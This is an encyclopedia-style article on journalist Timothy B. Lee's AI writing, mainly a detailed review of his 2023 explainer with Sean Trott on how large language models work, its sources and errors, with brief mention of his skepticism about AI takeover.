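# Timothy B. Lee's AI writing for Ars Technica: the language model explainer and his doubts about AI takeover

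## Who is Timothy B. Lee, and what has he written about AI for Ars Technica?

Timothy B. Lee is an American journalist who writes about technology, economics and public policy, and since 2023 has focused mainly on artificial intelligence (AI). He was on the staff of the technology news site Ars Technica from 2017 to 2021 and now runs Understanding AI, a Substack newsletter. In July 2023 he and Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, published a long explainer of the technology behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. It appeared first in the newsletter and a few days later on Ars. Lee has also written, mostly in the newsletter, about whether AI could take over the world, which he thinks is unlikely.

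The explainer is about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is made of simple mathematical functions, called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes a result on. The weights, also called parameters, start at random values. A training algorithm runs the network on many examples, each time shifting the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. Lee illustrates this in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024) with a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. If the picture shows a two, training strengthens the connections that raise the probability of "2" and weakens those that favour other digits.

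Parameter counts show roughly how much the technology has grown. A document reader that the French computer scientist Yann LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, had 60 million. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, according to Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*.

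Lee's writing on AI takeover uses a different vocabulary. Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or months. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Many people who worry about a takeover fear that a fast takeoff would leave no time to get alignment right.

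### Training and early career

Lee grew up in Minnesota, earned his first degree at the state university and worked as a staff writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He then studied computer science at Princeton under Ed Felten. There he helped create RECAP, a program that makes court documents from the federal judiciary's paywalled records website available for free. He received his master's degree in 2010, according to *About Me*.

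Lee took Princeton's course on artificial intelligence in the autumn of 2008, and he recalls leaving the lecture on neural networks with the impression that they "had become a backwater". In the same building, a team led by Fei-Fei Li was assembling ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition four years later. Lee therefore has a computer scientist's general training, which most reporters on AI lack, but he finished it before researchers had shown how well the methods behind today's AI work. He learned what he knows about LLMs afterwards, largely by reading papers as a journalist.

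He went to work at Ars full-time after graduate school, moved on to the Washington Post and Vox, and returned in 2017 for what he counts as his third stint at the site. In 2018 he wrote an in-depth Ars piece on convolutional networks, the type that LeCun developed for reading digits and that AlexNet applied to photographs. In two footnotes to their 2023 article, Lee and Trott refer readers to "Tim's 2018 explainer" for topics they chose to leave out: the activation function, which a neuron applies to its weighted sum before passing the result on, and the workings of backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how much each parameter should change.

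### The newsletter and the explainer

Lee left Ars in 2021 to write newsletters full-time. He wrote the first, Full Stack Economics, for 18 months, then suspended it in early 2023 to start Understanding AI. In Full Stack Economics' *I started a newsletter about AI*, he called the new newsletter "an experiment" and told subscribers he would return to the old one within a couple of months if Understanding AI failed to find readers.

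In *Let's learn about AI together*, his launch post for Understanding AI, Lee wrote that ChatGPT had surprised him more than self-driving cars or voice assistants did. He planned to cover how the technology works, the law and policy around it, its effect on jobs, companies' strategies, and philosophical questions such as whether LLMs understand language the way people do. He expected work on each subject to help with the others, and wrote that technology explainers would sharpen his thinking about philosophy and policy. The language model explainer and the essays on AI takeover both came out of this plan.

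Understanding AI's *Sitemap* (2023) lists eleven posts that the newsletter published before the explainer, including pieces on copyright lawsuits, voice cloning, the Hollywood writers' strike and human translators. Lee usually wrote about an article a week, but he described the explainer as the result of two months of in-depth research.

The explainer came out in Lee's newsletter on 27 July 2023. Ars had republished it under a new headline by 31 July, when Greenhalgh (2023), a university teacher, linked to the Ars version in a short bookmark post that used the headline as its title, *A jargon-free explanation of how AI large language models work*. Lee seems to have written the biographical note at the end for Ars readers, since it says he was on the staff there from 2017 to 2021 and "recently launched a new newsletter", which the newsletter's subscribers already knew. He had left Ars about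 two years before the piece appeared, though the byline can give the impression that he wrote it as a staff reporter and went independent later.

Trott was then an assistant professor at San Diego, studying how humans and LLMs understand language, and he wrote a newsletter called The Counterfactual. He and Lee do not say who contributed what to the article, so dividing the credit is mostly guesswork, but one point is attributed to Trott by name. It concerns tests of whether LLMs can reason about what other people believe, on which GPT-4 had scored about 95 percent. Trott cautions that a model might pass by exploiting some accidental feature of the questions, much as Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century for doing sums, was actually reacting to his questioners' body language. Psychologists who test animals and infants learn to look for this kind of error, so this is probably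 the clearest case of a cognitive scientist improving on what a technology reporter would have written alone.

### Translations and use in teaching

In 2024, Rubén Alvarez Escobar and Sylvia Elena Rodríguez translated Lee and Trott's explainer into Spanish as *Grandes modelos de lenguaje (LLM)*, and two other people reviewed the translation. Later that year, Carlos Dutra translated the explainer into Portuguese as *Grandes modelos de linguagem, explicados com o mínimo de matemática e jargão*.

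Parts of the article were hard to translate into Spanish because they depend on English words with two meanings. When a pun did not work in Spanish, the translators wrote a new one. For example, they replaced "Fruit flies like a banana" with a Spanish sentence about a table that "feels" cold, which a very literal reader might take to mean that the table senses the cold. They often printed the English technical terms beside the Spanish ones, explaining that the field had not settled on translations for many of its concepts.

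Teachers have used the article too. *Writing Machines* (Burton and Vee, 2024), the syllabus for a University of Pittsburgh course on the history of automated writing, lists the newsletter version as the first reading of the term, before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. The course counted towards writing requirements in both the arts and computing schools, so the instructors needed something that students with no programming experience could follow. Greenhalgh's bookmark is weaker evidence, because he saved the Ars version for his classes but noted that he had not read it yet.

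Another sign of the article's reach is that Ramos (2024), a professor in California, credits it as one basis for *How LLM AI Works*, a very short guide that also draws on a book by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Ramos begins by saying that LLMs process tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Lee and Trott had put that in a footnote and written about "words" throughout.

### The copyright article at Ars

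Lee wants readers to fund the newsletter entirely and has no outside investors. But he says in *About Timothy B. Lee* that he sometimes earns money by syndicating articles to sites like Slate and Ars Technica, his old employer, or by freelancing for them.

Early in 2024, Ars and the newsletter Understanding AI both ran an article by Lee and the law professor James Grimmelmann on the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. The newspaper had sued in December 2023 over the use of its journalism in training. Lee and Grimmelmann disagreed with the many people in the AI industry who expected the suit to fail. The newsletter's version, *Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*, begins with one of those people, the author Daniel Jeffries, who gave the Times "a near zero probability of winning". The central issue was fair use, the American legal doctrine that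 permits some copying without the owner's consent.

The fullest response came from another copyright scholar, Sag, whose *A response to Lee and Grimmelmann* goes through their case point by point. Lee and Grimmelmann had cited MP3.com, a music service that many users thought perfectly reasonable, to show that a useful product with some claim to fairness can still lose in court. They had argued that copying which is fair on a small academic scale may stop being fair when a large company does it for profit. They had also asked an image generator for an Italian plumber from a video game and got Nintendo's Mario. And they thought that a growing market in licences for training data would weaken the AI companies' defence, because publishers could then point to lost sales.

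Sag accepted some of these points and disputed others. He replied that Lee and Grimmelmann's plumber was a special case, since Mario dominates the pictures of Italian plumbers in games, and that prompts for Kenyan cyclists or Australian novelists don't cause the same problem. He considered the licensing argument circular and pointed out that courts had already rejected it in two cases about scanned books. He also suspected that GPT-4 had fetched the Times's articles from the internet rather than memorised them in training, but acknowledged that this was a gut feeling. None of his objections undermine the article's main claim, which he agreed with and which was only that the Times might win and that AI developers should take the possibility seriously.

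### Explaining and arguing

Lee often explains a technical subject and takes a side in the same article, as he does in the copyright piece. His history of deep learning is mostly a straightforward account of Fei-Fei Li, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, but it ends with an argument. Each of the three had persisted with an idea that most colleagues dismissed. Lee concluded that the industry should not become too attached to its new orthodoxy, the belief that ever larger models trained on ever more data will keep improving. He saw "at least a chance" that this approach would stall within a few years.

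The explainer contains less opinion than Lee's essays on AI takeover. Lee and Trott base it on research papers, including studies from Google, Redwood Research, Tel Aviv University and Brown University. They report both sides of the dispute over whether LLMs truly understand language and say it may be impossible to resolve. Trusting Lee's account of how language models work is therefore not a reason to agree with him about takeover.

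Outside praise for the newsletter has tended to focus on its sober tone. Reason's *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi* praised Lee for treating AI "like a normal newsworthy subject" and for his original reporting on companies. Lee occasionally writes for Reason, a libertarian magazine, so this is a friendly review. Some of his headlines show his own leanings. In 2023 he wrote that Congress should not rush into regulating AI. That spring he also argued that AI would not cause mass unemployment, because most of the American economy delivers physical goods and services, such as houses and haircuts, which software changes only slowly. The newsletter's position on this has varied, and Understanding AI's *Sitemap* (2025) includes a post titled "It's time to take AI job loss seriously".

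Lee has written about self-driving cars more than any other subject. Understanding AI's *Sitemap* (2024) lists about fifteen posts on them for that year alone. He made stronger claims about their safety in his headlines as the cars drove more miles. In 2023 he wrote that driverless cars "may already be safer" than human drivers, and by early 2025, after 50 million miles, that the cars of Google's sister company Waymo "crash a lot less". These AI systems act in the physical world, under regulators, and outsiders can check their accident records. Lee has drawn on this reporting for the larger debate about AI, including in a 2024 post on what the AI safety movement could learn from the self-driving industry.

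Before the explainer came out, Lee published a post arguing that the debate was focusing on the wrong threats. "Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world" followed in the autumn of 2023.

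## How does the explainer say a language model predicts the next word?

Lee and Trott follow a piece of text through the model, from the numbers that represent each word to the prediction of the next one. They take most of their figures from GPT-3, the last model whose design OpenAI had described in detail. Their evidence of what happens inside a real model comes from research on models smaller than GPT-3.

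### Word vectors

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called a word vector, and similar words have similar vectors. Lee and Trott introduce the idea with map coordinates. Washington is at [38.9, 77], New York at [40.7, 74] and Paris at [48.9, -2.4], so a computer can tell from the numbers that Washington is near New York and far from Paris. A word vector likewise gives a word's position in a space of words, but this space needs hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The nearest neighbours of "cat" include "dog", "kitten" and "pet". Because the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" are similar, a model that learns that cats go to the vet can more easily infer that kittens probably do too.

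The numbers in a word's vector come from training. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described the two simple networks behind Google's word2vec project. One predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after. The other predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, because the network has to predict similar neighbours from them.

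These vectors also support a kind of arithmetic. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "biggest", subtracted "big" and added "small". The nearest word to the result was "smallest". Subtracting "big" leaves roughly the difference between an adjective and its superlative, which can then be added to another adjective. They excluded the three starting words from the search, so "small" could not be the answer.

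The method is often wrong. Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of this type and compared several networks trained on the same data. The best network on questions of meaning (capitals, currencies, family relations) got 55 percent of those right, though this somewhat understates its accuracy because they counted synonyms as mistakes. The vectors also pick up prejudices from the text. Lee and Trott point out that in some models, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "nurse".

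Word2vec has only one vector for "bank", whether the text is about money or rivers. An LLM also starts with a single vector but adjusts it to the context, so the two senses end up with different vectors. It also gives "magazine" different vectors in "John picks up a magazine" and "Susan works for a magazine", but these stay closer together because the meanings are related. Grammar alone often isn't enough to resolve such ambiguities. In "the customer asked the mechanic to fix his car", readers can tell whose car it is because they know what mechanics do.

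### Layers and hidden states

The model adds context through a stack of layers. Each layer is a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced at Google in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer takes in one vector per word and passes on an updated vector for each, which Lee and Trott call the hidden state.

Lee and Trott's example is a made-up two-layer model given the words "John wants his bank to cash the". The first layer marks "wants" and "cash" as verbs, because both words can also be nouns. The second adds that "bank" means a financial institution and that "his" refers to John. Their diagram shows these additions as notes in brackets beside the words, but a real model stores them by changing the numbers that represent each word, and people find those changes hard to interpret.

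GPT-3 has 96 layers and represents each word with a vector of 12,288 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for information about the word's context. Lee and Trott give the example of a model partway through a short story. By the 60th layer, its vector for "John" might record that he is the main character, comes from Minnesota, is in Boise and has lost his wallet. Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of starting again, so later layers can use or revise what earlier ones put there. Vaswani and colleagues add a position code to every word's vector at the start, because nothing else in their design would represent word order.

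The model uses only the last word's vector to make the prediction. It converts this vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

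### Attention

Inside each layer, the attention step moves information from one word's vector to another's. Lee and Trott compare it to a matchmaking service. For each word, the model computes a query vector, which describes what kind of word would be relevant to it, and a key vector, which describes the word itself. It compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. In the cheque example, the query for "his" might describe a noun for a male person. The key for "John" would match, so information about John moves into the vector for "his".

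Lee and Trott leave out the formula, which is short:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word. Q holds the queries, K holds the keys, and V holds the values, which are vectors containing the information to be moved. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and *d* is the number of entries in each query or key. Softmax converts each word's scores into weights that add up to one. Each word then receives a weighted average of the values.

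The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from Lee and Trott. The example uses the first three words, "John wants his", and ignores √d for now.

| Word | Dot product with the query for "his" | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| wants | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| his | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

About two-thirds of what "his" receives therefore comes from "John". The words after "his" contribute nothing, because the model blocks attention to later words. Otherwise it could copy the words it is learning to predict.

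Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, so its typical size grows with √*d*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores hamper training because softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one word, so small changes to the parameters hardly affect the result. In GPT-3, *d* is 128, so √*d* is about 11.3. The dot products in the table would have to be about 22.6, 0 and 11.3 to give the same weights.

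Each layer has many attention heads, which perform these operations in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. One head might match pronouns with nouns, and another might link "Joe" to "Biden". GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in all.

### Mary, John and the drink

Lee and Trott take a real example from a study by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", which a simple rule produces: list the names, drop any that appears twice and output the one left over.

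The researchers generated many such sentences from 15 templates. To find out which heads mattered, they ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with what that head had produced on a version with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for Mary over John shrank, the head had contributed to it. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that influence those.

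Three "Name Mover" heads near the end of the network copy a name into the vector for the last word, "to". Four "S-Inhibition" heads keep them from copying "John" by using information from the second "John" to make the Name Movers' queries match "John" less well. Two "Duplicate Token" heads earlier in the network detect that "John" has already appeared.

Lee and Trott describe only these nine heads, but Wang and colleagues found 26, in seven classes. Some detect the repeated name in another way. Others make the correct answer less likely, perhaps so that the model is less confident when it is wrong. Eight are backups, which took over the copying when the researchers disabled all three Name Movers, so the model's preference for Mary fell by only 5 percent.

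An experiment with misleading sentences gives good evidence that the account is at least partly right. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated John more likely than Mary 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent.

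This account is incomplete. With all other heads disabled, the 26 heads in the circuit preserved 87 percent of the preference for Mary. But a deliberate search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit must be missing something. Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward layers largely unexamined, even though the model could not do the task when every feed-forward layer after the first was disabled.

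GPT-2 small ranked Mary above John 99.3 percent of the time but gave Mary an average probability of only 49 percent. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model got 79.7 percent of such sentences right, presumably because the correct name had to rank above every other word, not just the other name. Lee and Trott point out that the nine heads explain why the model chose Mary over John, but not why it predicted a name at all. If the sentence were set at a restaurant, for example, the natural continuation of "John gave his keys to" would be "the valet". They like the study because it took five people and 25 pages to explain part of a single prediction.

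### The feed-forward layer

After attention, each word's vector goes separately through a feed-forward layer. No information moves between words here, but the vector already contains whatever the attention heads have copied into it. Vaswani and colleagues give the calculation as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the word's vector and b₁ and b₂ are adjustable constants. The weights in W₁ connect the vector to a wide row of "hidden" neurons. If a neuron's weighted sum, including b₁, is negative, the max function sets it to zero. W₂ then converts the results back into a vector of the original length.

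Most of GPT-3's parameters are in its feed-forward layers. Each word vector has 12,288 entries, and each layer has four times as many hidden neurons, 49,152. Each layer therefore has 2 × 12,288 × 49,152 weights, or about 1.2 billion, and the 96 layers together have about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters.

Attention accounts for most of the remaining parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, note that a typical transformer has half as many parameters in attention as in its feed-forward layers, which for GPT-3 means about 58 billion. Vectors for the 50,257 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary add 0.6 billion. Together with the feed-forward parameters, these come very close to the total of 174.6 billion that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) list for the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

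To find out what the hidden neurons respond to, Geva and colleagues at Tel Aviv University studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer and, for each neuron, retrieved the 25 sentence openings from the training data that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 openings shared.

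The researchers found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases". One in layer 13 responded to time ranges, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Most patterns up to layer 9 were about wording, often just the last word, while those from layer 10 on were more often about topic. The study covered only the inputs that activated each neuron most, so it doesn't show what weaker activations do.

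Lee and Trott add that a neuron's contribution to the vector can often be read as a tentative guess at the next word. Geva and colleagues checked this by converting each neuron's output into a ranking of the vocabulary. They compared the top-ranked word with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5 percent of the time, which is still rare but thousands of times better than chance.

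Individual neurons also rarely determine a layer's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. Researchers still treat feed-forward layers as stores of patterns and associated outputs, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

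### From Poland to Warsaw

The third study connects the feed-forward layers with word2vec. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), a follow-up to the first word2vec paper, the vector for "Madrid" minus the vector for "Spain" plus the vector for "France" is closest to the vector for "Paris". In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that LLMs sometimes use similar arithmetic to recall facts.

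Researchers gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the capital of France as an example and asked it for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the unfinished hidden state to see what word the model would have predicted. The top word was "Poland" from the 16th layer to the 19th, then "Warsaw" from the 20th layer to the last.

The switch happened when the 20th feed-forward layer added its output to the hidden state. Merullo and colleagues saved that output vector and inserted it while the model processed the meaningless string "table mug free China" repeated over and over. "Beijing" became the model's top prediction, even though nothing in the string mentioned capitals. Vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense worked the same way.

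Lee and Trott report the China example but not how often the method succeeds. Across all the countries tested, the right capital became the model's top choice 21.3 percent of the time. The figure was 53.5 percent for capitalisation and 7.8 percent for past tenses. To get these results, the researchers had to substitute the saved vector in several of the last feed-forward layers at once. The pattern appeared only for some relations where each item has its own partner, as with capitals, and not for those where several items share an answer, as with people and their nationalities. The vector does help, raising the correct capital from about 10th place to 3rd on average, but "Poland plus capital equals Warsaw" overstates how reliably the model reaches the right answer.

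One reason may be that a hidden state holds much more than meaning. According to *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), it includes information such as a word's spelling, and the arithmetic works properly only within the part that represents meaning.

Merullo and colleagues then disabled feed-forward layers to see what the model could still do. They removed the layers in groups, a sixth of them at a time, starting from the top, although Lee and Trott describe this as switching off the layer that turned Poland into Warsaw. The researchers compared questions that required the model to recall something with questions whose answer was already in the prompt. For capitals, they supplied the answer by adding sentences like "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" at the start of the prompt.

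Performance on recall collapsed much sooner. The clearest example is a task about the colours of objects, tested on BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. Removing 24 feed-forward layers cut accuracy by 73 points, to 1 percent, when the model had to produce a capitalised word that was not in the prompt, but by only 17 points when it could copy the word exactly from the prompt. All six models in the study showed the same general pattern. This supports Lee and Trott's account, in which attention retrieves information from the prompt and feed-forward layers supply what the model learned in training.

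### Training

These heads and neurons develop during training rather than being designed by hand. The model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, which needs no human labels because the text contains the answer. For example, the model should predict "sugar" after "I like my coffee with cream and". At first its predictions are random.

Lee and Trott compare the corrections to adjusting a shower. Someone using an unfamiliar tap turns the knob, turns it back if the water is too hot, and makes smaller adjustments as the temperature gets closer to right. The explainer then extends the comparison to 50,257 taps, one for each token, with a maze of pipes and valves behind them. Water should come only from the tap for the correct next word. When it comes out of other taps, an army of clever squirrels runs back along the pipes, tightening and loosening valves.

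In the explainer's plumbing analogy, the valves stand for the model's parameters. Turning on the water represents the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and the squirrels' run represents the backward pass. The backward pass relies on backpropagation, an algorithm that uses calculus to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Because one pipe can feed many taps, a change that helps the model predict one word may hurt its prediction of another, and the algorithm has to account for all of them.

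The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. In a made-up example, the model gives the correct word, "sugar", a probability of 0.1 and "milk" 0.3, so the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. By calculus, the score for "sugar" should rise in proportion to 0.9, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1, and the score for "milk" should fall in proportion to 0.3. Backpropagation carries these corrections back through the layers to every parameter. The corrections shrink as the probability of "sugar" approaches 1, much like the turns of the shower knob.

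GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens of text during training. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Brown and colleagues triple that to include the backward pass, which gives six operations per parameter per token. Six times 174.6 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations, the source of Lee and Trott's "300 billion trillion". By the later stages of training, the model processed 3.2 million tokens between parameter updates.

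Lee and Trott give two main reasons why an exercise as simple as predicting the next word produces such capable models. The first is scale. They estimate that a child hears about 100 million words by age ten, a tiny fraction of what GPT-3 processed. The second is that patterns in language often follow patterns in the world, so a model that learns which words go together also learns something about the things those words describe.

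Neither reason explains how a model does a particular task. In one test, Microsoft researchers had GPT-4 write code that drew a unicorn, then removed the horn, moved other parts of the body and asked the model to put the horn back. GPT-4 put it in the right place, although the version they tested had been trained only on text. Lee and Trott say nobody has any real insight into how it did this.

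## How accurate is the explainer, and what has changed since 2023?

Lee and Trott's account of GPT-3 mostly agrees with the research it draws on. Its mistakes are fairly small, though one affects the explainer's main example. A bigger problem for today's reader is that AI companies now rely heavily on training that goes beyond predicting the next word of existing text.

### Simplifications the footnotes admit

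Lee and Trott treat tokens as words and leave out the activation function. They also admit in a footnote that ChatGPT ran on a tuned successor to GPT-3.

Writing "words" instead of "tokens" does little harm. A reader of the newsletter asked how a model handles punctuation, giving the example that Rachael Ray finds inspiration in "cooking, her family, and her dog", which without the commas would mean that she cooks her family and her dog. In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee replied that a comma is probably a token with its own vector, which affects nearby words through attention. Trott explained that a program creates the tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging those that often occur together, until it reaches a vocabulary size the researchers have chosen.

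The activation function is a more serious omission. Without it, a feed-forward layer's two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to one, since (xW₁)W₂ = x(W₁W₂), and GPT-3's 49,152 hidden neurons per layer would add nothing. Lee and Trott say these neurons match patterns, but they leave out the function that keeps a neuron at or near zero until its pattern appears.

### What "bank" can learn from "cash"

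The explainer doesn't mention that GPT models block attention to later words, which makes its example "John wants his bank to cash the" misleading. In Lee and Trott's diagram, the second layer marks "bank" as a financial institution. The word "cash" comes after "bank", so it can't affect the vector for "bank" in any layer, though most readers will assume it was the clue. The only earlier words are "John wants his", which help somewhat because people rarely own riverbanks. The model can still predict a cheque because the vectors for "cash" and the final "the" can draw on "bank".

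The short story about John has a similar problem. Each mention of his name has its own vector, and only the vectors for mentions after he loses his wallet could include that fact.

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) treats this restriction as the main architectural difference between GPT models and BERT, an earlier Google model in which words can draw on text on both sides. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) shows that the restriction also causes practical problems. Programmers often use a model's vectors to measure how similar two texts are. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical vectors for their first three words, which makes the sentences look more alike than they are. The researchers gave the model each text twice and used only the vectors from the second copy, which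 can draw on the whole of the first. This improved results on a standard benchmark by over 9 percent without further training.

### Models, heads and word counts

Lee and Trott say that the Tel Aviv study of feed-forward layers used "a 16-layer version of GPT-2", but no GPT-2 model has 16 layers. The study, by Geva and colleagues, used a different transformer, Baevski and Auli's, which has a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens compared with GPT-2's 50,257. The study's general finding may well apply to GPT models too, but the error makes the evidence seem more closely connected to ChatGPT than it is.

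The explainer describes only nine of the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found, and Lee and Trott don't tell readers that they left any out. Leaving some out is reasonable, because Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, and it reproduced the model's preference about as well as the full circuit. But even the smaller circuit contained types of head that the explainer omits.

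They also say that GPT-3's training text contained about 500 billion words. The datasets that Brown and colleagues list total 499 billion tokens, not words, and OpenAI trained the model on only 300 billion tokens, counting repeats. OpenAI used less than half of the largest dataset, a filtered crawl of the web, but went through Wikipedia more than three times.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, reports 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens in a collection of web pages. At that ratio, GPT-3 would have processed about 210 billion words. This is still around 2,000 times what Lee and Trott think a child hears by age ten, so the correction doesn't change their point.

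### How much data a bigger model needs

Lee and Trott write that OpenAI's larger models did better only if the company "increased the amount of training data by a similar factor". They say this just after quoting the 2020 scaling paper, in which Kaplan and colleagues gave different advice. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty. They recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. With ten times the computing power, a company should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to large models such as GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and the larger ones did better without any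 extra data.

The explainer's rule is closer to that of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the computing power, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Their result differs from that of Kaplan and colleagues partly because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and normally falls as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small.

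Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
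| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |

Developers have since gone well past Chinchilla's ratio, as the Llama 3 figures from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) show. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated how to get the best model from a given training budget. But a company with many users also has to pay to generate every answer, so it may prefer to train a smaller model for longer.

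### Sam and the bag of popcorn

The explainer's most detailed evidence that larger models reason better comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. The model has to complete "She believes that the bag is full of", and the right answer is "chocolate", even though the text says there is none in the bag. In another type, someone moves an object while a character is away, and the model has to say where the character will look for it.

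The explainer's theory-of-mind scores come from an early version of a study by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski. In that version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the first GPT-3 solved about 40 percent of the tasks, comparable to children of three and a half. The explainer gives about 90 percent for the November 2022 version of GPT-3 and 95 percent for GPT-4. In the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), those last two scores fell to 20 and 75 percent, and GPT-4 matched six-year-olds.

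Most of the drop probably comes from stricter scoring. Each of the 40 tasks in the final version has eight stories: one with a false belief, three similar ones in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model that simply repeats the label now fails. To solve one task, a model must answer 16 prompts correctly, according to a 2023 draft with the same title. If a model got each prompt right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would solve about 19 percent of the tasks (0.9¹⁶). To solve 75 percent, it would need to get about 98 percent of the prompts right. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide. The trend that interested Lee and Trott remains, because the older models solved no tasks.

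The explainer briefly acknowledges that small changes to the stories made GPT-3 do much worse. The main source for this is Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, who altered Kosinski's stories so that Sam should no longer expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a high probability as her belief:

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
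|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Not all the results were bad for the model. When Ullman used the transparent bag but asked what Sam, who was delighted to find the bag, loves eating, the model favoured popcorn. He had first reported the opposite, and traced the mistake to an extra space in his prompt, which changed the model's answer but would not change a person's view of what Sam believes.

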